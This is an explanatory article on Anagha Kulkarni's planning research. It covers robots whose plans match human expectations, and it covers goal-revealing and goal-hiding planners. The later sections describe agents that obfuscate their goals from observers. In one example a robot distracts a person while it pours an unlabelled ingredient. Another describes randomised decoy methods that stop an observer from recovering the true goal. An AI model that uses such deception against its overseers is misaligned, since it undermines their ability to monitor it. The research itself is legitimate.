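# Anagha Kulkarni and AI planning that accounts for human expectations

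## Education, career and the problem Kulkarni worked on

Anagha Kulkarni is a computer scientist in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out which actions will reach a goal. Kulkarni received a PhD from Arizona State University in 2021, as a member of Subbarao Kambhampati's Yochan research group, and then became an AI research scientist at Invitae, a genetic testing company. Most of Kulkarni's published papers concern robots and other AI systems that act while a person watches. Their central idea is that a system that plans using only its own description of what it can do may puzzle or alarm people who have a different description in mind, so it should plan using both.

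### How a sensible plan can look wrong

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015), which Kulkarni co-wrote, gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room that is too bright. It can adjust the window blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot cannot easily move around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but people in the room who do not know about this limitation would think it was malfunctioning.

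The robot is the *agent*, the system that makes and carries out a plan, and the person watching is the *observer*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that takes the agent from its starting state to its goal, and its *cost* is the total cost of those actions. The agent plans with the *agent's model*, which describes each action's preconditions (what it requires), effects (what it changes) and cost. The observer's *mental model* is what they believe the agent's model contains, and it may be wrong or incomplete. In the light bulb example, the two models need to differ only in the cost of the robot's movement. An *expected plan* is one that would be best if the observer's mental model were true, which in this room means using the blinds or the switch.

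The observer's mental model describes what the observer expects the robot to do, but the robot may be unable to do it, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. For example, people may expect a robot to close the blinds when it cannot reach the window. The robot therefore has to look among the plans that work in its own model and use the mental model to judge how they will appear. Failing that, it can try to change the mental model, for instance by explaining that it has trouble moving.

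Planning researchers had already built systems that model the people around them, to predict what those people will do and stay out of their way. Zhang and colleagues describe their problem as one level deeper, because the robot needs a model of how the human sees it. The robot can't observe the human's view directly, so it must learn an approximation or make assumptions, which causes much of the difficulty in the later work.

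Kulkarni and the co-authors distinguish several ways of taking an observer into account. An *explicable* plan is close to what the observer expects the agent to do. A *legible* plan helps the observer work out the agent's goal during execution. A *predictable* plan lets the observer anticipate the agent's next steps. An *obfuscatory* plan achieves the goal while keeping the observer unsure of the goal or the next steps.

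A robot's behaviour can have one of these properties and lack another. Switching off the lights is an explicable way to darken the room, but an observer who thought the robot was equally likely to close the blinds could not have predicted it until the robot set off towards the switch. A robot may also reveal early on exactly what it is about to do, even if the action is bizarre.

Sreedharan and colleagues turn the first three notions into scores that a planner can maximise:

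- For explicability, they measure the distance between the agent's plan and each expected plan, and keep the smallest. The smaller it is, the higher the score. The distance may be a difference in cost or in the actions that the two plans contain.
- For legibility, they suppose that the observer has a set of candidate models of the agent, which may differ only in the goal. They keep those candidates under which the observed plan would reach the candidate's goal. The score is proportional to one divided by the ambiguity that remains, and the simplest measure of ambiguity is the number of candidates left.
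- For predictability, they take the part of the plan already carried out and count the ways in which, by the observer's mental model, the agent could still complete the task. The score is proportional to one divided by that count, so a beginning with one possible ending scores twice as high as a beginning with two.

An agent can obfuscate its goals and plans with the same methods it uses to reveal them. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) treats hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility and hiding a plan as the inverse of predictability. An agent that can work out how many goals an observer still considers possible can act to make that number small for a teammate or large for an adversary. Kulkarni's thesis is based on this symmetry. In most of the work, the observer only watches, without intervening or pursuing a task of their own.

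### Arizona State and the collaborators

Before the PhD, Kulkarni took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Southern California and worked there with T. K. Satish Kumar on multi-agent path planning, which finds routes for several agents moving through the same space. Kulkarni joined Arizona State in 2015. A team biography on Microsoft's site for a student competition, written in the second year of the PhD, lists Kulkarni's interest as making robots behave comprehensibly for the sake of human-robot teams. Underline's speaker profile, *Anagha Kulkarni*, from the fifth year, also lists privacy-preserving planning. Kulkarni's papers follow the same order, starting with robots that meet human expectations and later adding robots that conceal information.

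Yu Zhang, then a postdoctoral researcher in the Yochan group, led the first explicability paper, the one with the light bulbs. The group posted it in 2015 and presented it at a robotics conference in 2017. Kulkarni then led a follow-up that measures how far a plan is from the expected ones. Tathagata Chakraborti, a fellow student, also worked on the follow-up and led the augmented-reality projects described below and the taxonomy of competing terms. In the acknowledgements of their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call Chakraborti the driving force behind several of its topics.

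Kulkarni wrote the papers on hiding and revealing goals with Kambhampati and Siddharth Srivastava, a professor at Arizona State. These papers include a 2019 framework for both tasks and a 2020 paper on an agent watched by friends and adversaries at once. Kulkarni and Srivastava also worked on robots that offer help to a person who sees only part of what the robot does. With Sarath Sreedharan, another student in the group, Kulkarni worked on environment design, which means changing the surroundings or the rules in advance so that the agent's behaviour is easier to interpret. They also worked on a probabilistic account that unifies the separate measures. David E. Smith, formerly of NASA's Ames Research Center, was a co-author on both projects with Sreedharan and on the taxonomy.

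Kulkarni's 2021 thesis, *Synthesis of Interpretable and Obfuscatory Behaviors in Human-Aware AI Systems*, brings this work together. Its main claim is that a single algorithmic framework can produce both interpretable and obfuscatory behaviour. Kambhampati supervised the thesis, and the other committee members were Smith, Srivastava, Zhang and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research. In 2022 the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) gave it an honourable mention for its best dissertation award.

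In the poster *Synthesis of Interpretable and Obfuscatory Behaviors in Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kulkarni, then a doctoral candidate, argues for the research with a different example. A smart car that expects its driver to take the wheel suddenly, without allowing for human response time, has not taken the human into account at all. Kulkarni also gives a practical reason for environment design. Explicable behaviour is sometimes impossible or too expensive in the existing surroundings, and changing them can be worthwhile where a robot repeats the same tasks.

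Morgan & Claypool published the book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati in 2022, and the authors posted the text online in 2024. It is the fullest single account of the group's programme, covering explanation and lying as well as the topics in Kulkarni's thesis.

### A workspace with holograms

An agent can also display its intentions. In 2017 Chakraborti, Kulkarni and Sreedharan entered a concept for a "factory of the future" in Microsoft's Imagine Cup, a student technology competition. Their team was one of 12 in the US finals, according to ASU News' *ASU team connects humans, robots through common language* (2017).

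Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) describe the system in *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*. They note that speech and gesture are noisy and ambiguous, which matters when a person works next to a robot arm. Factories already make workers wear helmets and goggles, so they could add a headset. The team used Microsoft's HoloLens, which overlays three-dimensional images on the wearer's view of the room.

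In their demonstration, a robot sets out to build a tower from blue, red and green blocks. The wearer sees an upward arrow over the block the robot is about to pick up and a red cross over those it plans to use later. The wearer pinches the air over the green block to claim it. The robot replans with an orange block, and the arrow moves to it. This settles the conflict before either of them reaches for a block. The holograms can also mark a safety zone around the robot or show the wearer objects hidden from view.

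The other half of the system sends information from the person to the robots. The person wears an EEG headset, which records electrical activity in the brain, and the robots can check a shared server for signs of stress or surprise. If a robot reaches for a tool that the person has already claimed, the person's brain response to the error could signal the robot to stop. Over time, the robot could also learn from signs of stress to avoid the behavior that causes it. The team acknowledged that the HoloLens of the time was heavy and blocked peripheral vision, which made it somewhat unsuitable for long shifts.

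The 2017 holograms mostly annotate a plan the robot has already made. In *Projection-Aware Task Planning and Execution for Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati had the robot consider, while still planning, what it would be able to project, which can change the plan it chooses. In their taxonomy, Chakraborti and colleagues describe the resulting plans as suboptimal but easier to predict. This trade-off between optimality and clarity runs through the rest of Kulkarni's research.

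### Invitae and planning under uncertainty

After the PhD, Kulkarni worked as an AI Research Scientist at Invitae, according to the author biography in the book by Sreedharan and colleagues. One paper from that period is *Trajectory Constraint Heuristics for Optimal Probabilistic Planning* (Peterson, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), which Kulkarni wrote with two Invitae colleagues and two researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It covers planning problems that have no observer and in which actions have uncertain results. A solution must give an action for every situation that may arise, and the best solution has the lowest expected cost.

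Programs that search for the best solution rely on a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true cost, researchers call it admissible, and the search can use it without missing the best solution. Estimates closer to the true cost save the program work. A common way to get an admissible estimate is to assume that the agent can choose the result of each action, but this can put the estimate far below the true cost. For example, if a zero-cost action reaches the goal one time in a million and otherwise leads to a dead end, the estimate for the whole problem is zero.

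Peterson and colleagues split the problem into subproblems according to how the first few uncertain actions turn out. They estimate the cost of each subproblem and average the estimates, weighted by the probability of each case. Their smallest example has one action, which costs 1, reaches the goal half the time and otherwise changes nothing. The true expected cost is 2. The usual pretence gives 1, as if the first try always worked. If they fix the result of the first try, success costs 1 and failure followed by an assumed success costs 2, so the estimate becomes

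(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.5.

If they fix two tries, it rises to

(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 3) = 1.75.

They prove that the average remains admissible if the cases do not overlap, if together they cover everything that can happen, and if each restriction on an action's results has the same probability wherever the action is available. The best solution to the original problem can be applied in every subproblem, and the weighted average of its costs there equals its original cost. The best solution to each subproblem costs no more than that solution does in the same subproblem, so the average of the estimates cannot be too high.

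The number of possible cases grows quickly, so the method must be selective. It finds the least likely result that the optimistic plan behind the usual estimate depends on, then splits the problem into cases where that result does and does not happen. The experiments allowed up to two such restrictions per subproblem.

The method suits problems in which an agent must pay for information before it can act. In the main example, which is a natural one for a company that sells medical tests, a provider wants an insurer to reimburse a patient's care. The provider must decide which facts about the patient and the patient's relatives to look up, and at what cost, before choosing a rule that justifies the claim. The usual estimate is based on every fact turning out favorably. The two-restriction version solved seven of ten such problems within the ten-minute limit. With LAO\*, one of the two search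 algorithms tested, it was at least eleven times as fast as the standard estimates on the five problems that both solved, and it solved two more on which the standard estimates ran out of time.

The gains do not carry over to every kind of problem. On block-stacking puzzles from planning competitions, where there is no information to acquire, the agent can soon use up the restricted actions and go back to picking convenient results. One of these puzzles took 71 seconds with the new method and about 4 with a standard estimate. Two rival methods that account for probabilities had no open-source versions available, so the comparison leaves out some of the strongest competition.

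Kulkarni returned to adversarial settings in 2023, in a paper with Brittany Cates and Sreedharan on planning to entrap an attacker. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Kulkarni's Arizona State work under *Anagha Kulkarni 0002*. That entry omits the 2022 paper because dblp has a separate entry for Kulkarni at Invitae. The Anagha Kulkarni at San Francisco State University is a different computer scientist.

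Invitae, the company Kulkarni had joined, filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2024 with liabilities of more than $1.6 billion, about three times its assets, according to G2 Intelligence's *Labcorp Goes on Spring Spending Spree* (2024). The laboratory company Labcorp won the auction for its business with a bid of $239 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Labcorp picks up Invitae portfolio for $239M in bankruptcy sale*, and Labcorp (2024) announced in August that the purchase was complete. G2 Intelligence expected most of Invitae's employees to move to Labcorp. It is unclear whether Kulkarni was still at Invitae by then, or what post Kulkarni holds now.

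## Computing plans that match what people expect

Explicable plans often cost a robot more, as in the room with the light bulbs. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the planner look for the plan that minimises

cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan.

The weight α sets how much extra plan cost the robot accepts to look sensible. When α is zero, the robot ignores the observer. As α grows, the robot moves towards the workable plan closest to the expected one, regardless of cost.

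The robot can calculate a plan's cost from its own model, but the plan's distance from what the observer expects depends on the observer's mental model. If someone can write that model down, the robot can work out the expected plans and measure how far its own plan is from them. Otherwise, it can learn from examples how people react to plans. Kulkarni worked on a method for each case, and in both the observer already knows the robot's goal.

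### When the mental model is unknown

Zhang and colleagues assume that people make sense of a plan by connecting each action with a task. For instance, an observer may see a series of arm movements as picking up a cup. If the observer cannot connect an action with any task, the action is inexplicable. A plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that the observer can connect with a task.

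The worked example is a rover on a grid that has to put a resource in a storage area and observe two locations. As each action happens, the observer tries to label it "collect", "store" or "observe", without knowing the rest of the plan. The rover drives to a resource and loads it, so the observer labels both actions "collect" and expects "store" next. Instead, the rover drives towards a location it has to observe. This surprises the observer, but "observe" still fits. When the rover then goes back to the square it has just left, no label fits.

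A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, learns from such examples to predict the labels for a new plan. Its inputs are the description of each action and the facts that are true after it. The method can also use details such as how smoothly the robot moves or how close it comes to a person, but the simulated tests did not include them.

The planner uses the predictions while building the plan. For each state it could move to next, it estimates the remaining actions by solving a simplified version of the problem. The conditional random field then labels both the actions so far and the estimated ones. The planner combines the resulting score with its usual estimate of the remaining cost and moves to the state with the best combined value.

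Zhang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated rover that had secret extra places to visit, so parts of its route looked pointless to anyone who knew only the public goal. A program, rather than people, labelled the actions, mainly by marking an action as inexplicable if it brought the rover no closer to the public goal. The predicted scores were rough, generally falling between 50% and 150% of the true ones, but the planner that used them produced significantly more explicable plans than an ordinary planner in every trial. The comparison covered only problems where the ordinary planner's plan had a predicted score below 0.85.

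The paper reports that the new planner's plans are about 10% longer. Across its six trials, though, the ordinary planner averaged 23.1 steps and the new one 24.6, an increase of about 6.5%. The increase in single trials ranged from under 1% to almost 12%. These figures are for a planner that used predicted predictability instead of explicability, and the paper gives none for explicability alone.

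In the test with people, a physical robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one scenario, the plan that took the least effort left the heavy block in place and put both light blocks on top of it. To an observer who could not tell the blocks apart, moving the heavy block made more sense, because it took fewer actions, though it required more effort.

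The team recruited 13 people on campus to watch videos of the robot solving eight problems, each with an explicable plan and a cost-optimal plan. The participants labelled each action and rated each plan from 1 to 10. They could connect 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans with the task, compared with 77.8% in the cost-optimal plans. The mean rating was 9.65 for the explicable plans and 6.92 for the cost-optimal ones. The ratings were fairly consistent with the labels, which supports using the share of labelled actions to measure how comprehensible a plan is.

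The team chose problems on which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller across ordinary tasks. The experiment used only one task label, "building tower", so it did not test whether the method can tell several tasks apart. The team made plans by hand for just 23 problems, then renamed the blocks to produce about 15,000 training samples.

### When someone can write the mental model down

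In factories and homes, people often have clear norms for how to do a task, and a designer can turn those norms into a mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues add the case of search and rescue, where a person and a robot may start with the same model but end up with different ones as the robot's sensors pick up more information. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the robot has such a model and uses it to generate the expected plans. A three-page conference version with the same title (Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, 2019) covers one of the two experiments.

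They compare the robot's plan with an expected plan using three distances, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- The action distance is 1 − (number of actions in both plans ÷ number of actions in either plan). It ignores order and repetition.
- The causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link joins an action to the next one if the action produces a fact that the next one requires.
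- The state-sequence distance goes through the two plans step by step, applies the formula to the facts that hold at each step and averages the results. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as 1.

Their example of a car changing lanes shows why one distance is not enough. In the explicable plan, the car switches on its left signal and then changes lanes in three small moves to the left. In the inexplicable plan, it signals after the moves. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0.

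The state-sequence distance reflects the difference. Suppose each state consists of the car's position, from 0 in the old lane to 3 in the new one, and whether the signal is on.

| After action | Early signal (expected) | Late signal | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 0, signal on | position 1, signal off | 1 |
| 2 | position 1, signal on | position 2, signal off | 1 |
| 3 | position 2, signal on | position 3, signal off | 1 |
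| 4 | position 3, signal on | position 3, signal on | 0 |

The average is 3/4. The causal-link distance depends on how the designer writes the mental model. If the first move requires the signal to be on, the expected plan has a link from the signal to that move, and the late plan lacks it. If each later move requires the position that the previous move reached, both plans have two links between moves. The plans then share two of three distinct links, so the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

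People mark each action in the robot's plan 1 if it is explicable and 0 if not, and the plan's score is the average. An observer who objects only to the late signal gives the plan containing it a score of 3/4. That plan's state-sequence distance is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence, since the plan with the early signal has a distance of 0 and a score of 1.

A regression model then learns to predict the score from the three distances, so the data determine how much each distance matters. Kulkarni and colleagues call the prediction the "explicability distance", a confusing name for a score where higher is better. They measure the distances to whichever expected plan is closest overall. Because nobody knows which plan an observer has in mind, the closest plan is a stand-in and the learned score is an approximation, as Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge.

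The planner uses a procedure called *reconciliation search*, which repeatedly extends the partial plan with the highest predicted score and drops any that exceed a cost limit. It scores each partial plan by comparing it with a plan that reaches the same state in the mental model. This scoring assumes that such a plan exists.

The search generates every loop-free plan within the cost limit, because a plan's score can rise or fall as the search adds actions, and the first complete plan may not be the best. For example, suppose a car turns left into a parking space, parks and then switches on its left signal. The first two actions make sense, so the score stays at 1 until the signal lowers it to 2/3. Another plan might start with an odd action, scoring 0, and continue with three sensible ones, ending at 3/4. The search would extend the plan with the better start and so complete the worse plan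 first. The number of plans to generate can be very large, but a user can stop the search early and take the best plan so far.

This search looks for the highest-scoring plan under a cost limit, and cost makes no difference below that limit. It does not minimise the weighted sum of cost and distance that defines the task.

### Tests with drivers and a delivery robot

The team generated 40 plans for a simulated car across 16 problems. Twenty licensed drivers scored about eight plans each, which gave 159 samples. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and a designer built the mental model from the majority answers. For example, all 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, and 16 wanted it to stay in the centre of its lane.

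The best regression method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It reached an R² of 0.90, accounting for 90% of the variation in the scores. Ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, reached only 0.54. Either the distances affect the scores in a complicated way or the random forest fitted its small sample too closely.

The planner then solved 13 test problems, and 10 people scored the results. They scored the explicable plans higher than the optimal plans on all 13. The explicable plan was less efficient than the optimal one on seven problems. On the other six it was just as efficient, so the car only had to pick the right plan among several optimal ones, as with the early signal.

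The delivery robot carries parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Its lowest-cost plan takes a device and a drink together, although the cup may tip and spill onto the device. A domain expert wrote the mental model and gave this combination a higher cost, so the expected plan makes separate trips. With 40 training samples, the random forest reached an R² of 0.75. Nine people judged pictures of the robot's plans for eight new problems and again scored the explicable plans higher. Every explicable plan had a higher cost than the lowest-cost plan because of the extra trips.

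The results are consistent, but the samples are small, and Kulkarni and colleagues do not clearly state whether they measured R² on plans that the regression model had not seen. This matters because a random forest can nearly memorise a small data set. The 159 driving samples cover only 40 plans, so even if the team set some samples aside at random for testing, the training data probably included other people's scores for the same plans.

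The car's mental model may not match any one driver's expectations, because it combines majority answers and leaves out two questions on which the drivers were almost evenly split. Those questions were whether the car should signal as soon as it drifts from the centre of the lane, and whether it should always move over for a parked emergency vehicle or only when possible. A car with one regular passenger would need a model based on that passenger's answers.

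The published tally and the text also conflict on four-way stops. In the tally, 15 of the 20 drivers wanted the car to wait until the junction was clear, but according to the text, a majority wanted it to go when its turn came, and the designer built the model that way. Either the tally is reversed or the model goes against what most of the drivers wanted.

The delivery experiment has a different weakness. The spill is a real risk, so people may have preferred separate trips for safety. In that case, the robot mainly needed more accurate action costs in its own model, and the experiment is weaker evidence for the value of meeting expectations.

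### Changing the plan or correcting the observer

A robot can also keep its optimal plan and explain it. Kambhampati (2019), in *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes explanation as *model reconciliation*, which is unrelated to reconciliation search. The robot looks for the smallest set of corrections to the observer's mental model that would make its plan look right. For instance, the tower-building robot could point out which block is heavy. In studies that used maps of a planning problem, people understood such explanations and believed they were necessary, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026).

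Kulkarni and colleagues argue for changing the plan when communication is burdensome. An explanation takes up the observer's attention, especially if it contains several corrections or comes during a critical mission. A plan close to the expected one avoids this, and it may be the only option if the robot cannot communicate.

The argument fails when meeting expectations is impossible or too inefficient. Kambhampati points out that the robot then has to explain its behaviour. It can also combine the two approaches by choosing a somewhat less efficient plan that needs a shorter explanation. Kambhampati cites a study by the group in which people needed explanations less when the behaviour was explicable.

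### Learning expectations without a written model

Kulkarni's two methods are for problems in which each action has a known result. Yu Zhang, who led the first explicability paper, later extended the idea to uncertain results and continuous movement. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, that maximises

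expected reward − λ × difference between the agent's behaviour and the expected behaviour.

The weight λ has the same role as α. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different courses of events under the agent's policy are from the probabilities the observer assigns to them.

To learn what people expect, the method has them watch pairs of short clips and choose the one they expected more. Their choices depend on how likely they think the agent is to choose an action and how likely they think each result of that action is. Learning these two probabilities separately would be impractical, but Gong and Zhang show that the agent needs only the sum of their logarithms, which it can learn as a single reward for expected behaviour.

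Their driving study shows how meeting expectations can be dangerous. A car is travelling on a road slippery with sleet when the car in front suddenly slows down. Of 14 people, 12 expected braking to slow the car effectively. A policy that did not account for expectations changed lanes at once. A policy learned only from people's expectations braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. The combined policy braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.0 for changing lanes at once and 5.9 for only braking.

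A weighted sum does not guarantee safety, since a large enough λ can make the agent follow a dangerous expectation. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) therefore adds a safety limit. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) extends this to reinforcement learning, with limits on both safety risk and loss of task quality. The method aims to keep the risk low during and after training. It assumes that the agent has already learned the reward for expected behaviour. The researchers tested it in simulations and on one robot, without a user study.

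A learned reward is easier to obtain than a full mental model, but it is less useful for explanation because the robot can infer from it only that people did not expect the behaviour. With a written model, the robot can also work out which of the observer's beliefs makes its plan look wrong.

Some recent work on explanation uses even simpler substitutes. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a household robot keeps a set of actions that a person would expect next. The set includes actions that follow from the person's order, actions that often occur together (such as opening a door and going through it), and sequences the person has already seen. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. For example, a robot that unexpectedly heads for the dishwasher would explain that it is going there to open the closed door.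 This method predicts surprise with little computation, but the robot does not change its plan to avoid surprising the person.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher. The agent estimates what the teacher believes it has learned. If the teacher's choices suggest this belief is wrong, the agent says what it already knows as well as what it is still unsure of.

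## Computing plans that reveal or hide a goal

The methods for explicable plans assume that the observer already knows the robot's goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) show in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* that a single algorithm can plan either to reveal the goal to an observer who does not know it or to hide it. They presented the work in 2019 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

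### What the observer can infer

In this framework, the observer has a correct description of the agent's actions and starting state, and a list of the agent's possible goals, but does not know which goal is the true one. Each action produces an observation, but several actions may produce the same one, so the observer cannot always tell which action the agent took. For instance, a sensor might detect that a robot has picked up a block, but not which block.

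The observer keeps a *belief state*, the set of world states that fit everything seen so far. After each observation, the observer considers every action the agent could have taken from each state in this set and keeps the results that would have produced that observation. A goal is still possible if it holds in at least one remaining state.

The agent can do the same calculation in advance, provided it knows what the observer can see. It can then look for a plan with the effect it needs:

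- A *k-ambiguous* plan reaches the true goal and leaves at least k of the listed goals possible at the end, counting the true one.
- A *j-legible* plan reaches the true goal and leaves at most j of them possible.

If the observer already knows the goal, the agent can instead hide or reveal its next steps. To hide them, it finds a plan whose observations also fit several other plans for the same goal, all far apart by the plan distances described earlier. To reveal them, it finds a plan whose observations fit only similar plans. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches a medical kit while the observer receives only coarse location readings. If several routes produce the same readings, the observer cannot tell which one the robot took.

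### One search for both tasks

The planner builds a plan one action at a time. For each partial plan, it tracks the agent's actual state and the observer's belief state. Only the *goal test* and the heuristic change with the task. The goal test determines whether a plan is complete, and the heuristic determines which partial plan to extend next.

To hide the goal, the planner picks k − 1 decoys from the list. The goal test requires the true goal to hold in the actual state and each decoy to hold somewhere in the belief state. The heuristic is

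distance from the actual state to the true goal + distance from the belief state to the farthest decoy.

If no plan works with those decoys, the planner tries another set.

To reveal the goal, the planner selects at least n − j of the n goals on the list for the observer to rule out. The goal test requires that none of the selected goals holds anywhere in the belief state. The heuristic subtracts the distance to these goals, so the planner favours partial plans that lead away from them.

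Two routes to the same actual state can leave the observer with different beliefs, so the full algorithm makes several passes. In the first pass, it compares routes only by the actual state and normally drops a route that returns to a state it has already visited. In each later pass, it uses more of the belief state to tell routes apart. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a plan if one exists, provided it can make all the passes.

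### Hiding a goal with blocks, and an ingredient with a robot

Their main example starts with four blocks stacked in the order B, C, A, D from top to bottom. The true goal is to have A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The observer can tell whether the robot takes a block off another block, stacks it on one, picks it up from the table or puts it down there, but not which block it is.

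The shortest plan has six actions. The robot moves B to the table, moves C to the table and then moves A onto B. Only one block can come off the tower at a time, so an observer who knows the starting tower can work out everything except where A ended up. B and D are both on the table, which rules out both decoy goals, so the plan reveals the real one.

With k = 3, the planner returns a plan with 12 actions. After putting A on B, the robot picks up C and puts it down, does the same with D, and finally stacks C on D. What the observer sees at the end now fits three stories:

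- The robot put A on B and later stacked C on D, which is what happened.
- The robot put A on B and later stacked D on C.
- The robot put A back on D and later stacked B on C.

All three goals are therefore possible, but four of the six extra actions are unnecessary. If the robot stacked C on D straight away, all three goals would still be possible and the plan would have eight actions. The search always extends the partial plan that looks best, which does not guarantee the shortest plan. The planner's 2-legible plan for this problem is also longer than necessary. It has eight actions and leaves two goals possible, while the six-action plan leaves only one.

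The team also demonstrated both tasks on a physical Fetch robot, which had to add sugar to a cup. The only other possible goal was to add salt. To hide the goal (k = 2), the robot distracted the person by asking them to stir, and poured sugar from an unlabelled container. To reveal it (j = 1), the robot asked the person to pass a labelled container of sugar and poured from that. In the robot's model, the first request makes the person inattentive and the second makes them attentive, but the team did not measure whether the requests had these effects.

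### How hard the problem is

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is *EXPSPACE-complete*. This means that the problem can be solved with memory that grows exponentially with the size of its description, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within that limit. The difficulty comes from the belief state, which has to record which states of the world are still possible. The smallest blocks problems in their tests have 26 yes-or-no facts, which allow about 67 million combinations, though most describe impossible arrangements.

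They tested the planner on 35 benchmark problems: 15 with blocks, 10 about storing crates and 10 about a robot with a gripper that carries objects between rooms. Each problem had five possible goals. The planner had to leave all five possible to hide the true goal, and at most three to reveal it.

| Problems | Time to hide | Actions to hide | Time to reveal | Actions to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
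| Blocks | 32 s | 9.3 | 204 s | 6.9 |
| Storage | 38 s | 7.8 | 14 s | 5.3 |
| Gripper | 56 s | 6.9 | 383 s | 6.8 |

These are averages, and the times varied widely between problems. Plans that hide the goal are longer because they include actions that only waste time. Legible plans took much longer to find in two of the three domains, and the planner found none for three of the 15 blocks problems and one of the ten gripper problems.

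Kulkarni and colleagues call these four problems unsolvable, but they ran only the first pass of the search. Their proof that the algorithm finds every existing plan therefore does not apply to the experiments, and a later pass might have found a legible plan.

### What the guarantees leave out

The definitions of k-ambiguous and j-legible plans describe an observer who reasons perfectly, but a person may miss a clue that a legible plan depends on. The team did not test the plans on people.

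The definitions also apply only to what the observer knows once the agent has finished. Kulkarni and colleagues motivate legibility with the example of a robot that assembles either chairs or tables. Both have legs, so when the robot is building a chair, it can make its goal clear early by starting with the seat. A j-legible plan could start with the legs instead, as long as the observer knows about the seat by the end.

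A belief state shows which goals are possible, but not how likely each one is. In the blocks example, B was already on C at the start, so a robot with that goal would have had nothing to do. An observer who expects robots to be efficient could rule out this decoy goal at the first move.

### An adversary with a copy of the planner

The planner always returns the same plan for the same inputs. An adversary who has a copy can run it on each possible goal, as if that goal were the true one, and see which run reproduces the observations. This may identify the true goal even though the observations fit k goals. Kulkarni and colleagues say that adding random noise to the heuristic can stop the attack. They do not prove this, and an adversary could still run the noisy planner many times and count how often each goal leads to the observed sequence.

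Kulkarni, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Resource Bounded Goal Obfuscation in Adversarial Environments*, took up the problem of security. As Chakraborti and colleagues explain the idea, a *secure* planner must return the same plan whichever of the k goals it receives as the true one. In their chapter on obfuscation, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to achieve this protection with random choices:

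1. Choose k goals at random, making sure that the true goal is among them.
2. Pick one of the k at random and run the planner as if that were the true goal.
3. Find a plan that produces the same observations but reaches the real goal, and carry it out.

In the blocks example, the planner might run with D on C as its goal. The robot would then carry out a plan that looks the same but puts A on B. An adversary who reruns the planner can discover that it ran with D on C, but the probability that this is the real goal is only 1/3. In general, the adversary can identify the true goal with probability at most 1/k, even with unlimited computing power. The proof requires the goals to be independent, and the bound would also fail if the adversary had reason to think one goal more likely from the start.

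An observer who watches several runs could also learn the agent's strategy, as Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020) point out about a different method of hiding goals. Choosing new random decoys for each run would not solve this, because if the agent pursues the same goal many times, only the true goal is certain to remain possible in every run.

### Friendly and hostile observers at once

A soccer player may need to signal to a teammate while misleading an opponent. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, extend the framework to such cases, and they published a short conference version in 2020. The agent can treat the observers differently only if they receive different information. A plan's score is

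(goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the friend) ÷ (number of listed goals − 1).

In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B have two packages each, which makes six possible pairs. The friend can use barcodes to tell which factory a package came from, but the adversary cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend has four pairs to consider and the adversary has six, so the score is 2/5. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows the exact pair and the adversary still has six to consider, so the score is 1, the maximum.

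An integer program, which expresses the problem as constraints on whole numbers, finds the best score for a given plan length. It achieved higher scores than an adapted version of the earlier search on three small domains. It could not run on three domains that were more complex, but the adapted search could, and its plans scored higher there than plans designed only to hide or only to reveal the goal.

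### Offering help and setting traps

*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) applies the same ideas to help that a person has not asked for. Suppose a person has to find a medical kit and does not know which room it is in. A robot that knows where the kit is can move it somewhere convenient, but this saves no effort if the person does not realise the kit is there and searches every room anyway. The robot therefore shows the person what is in its wagon before leaving the kit in a room.

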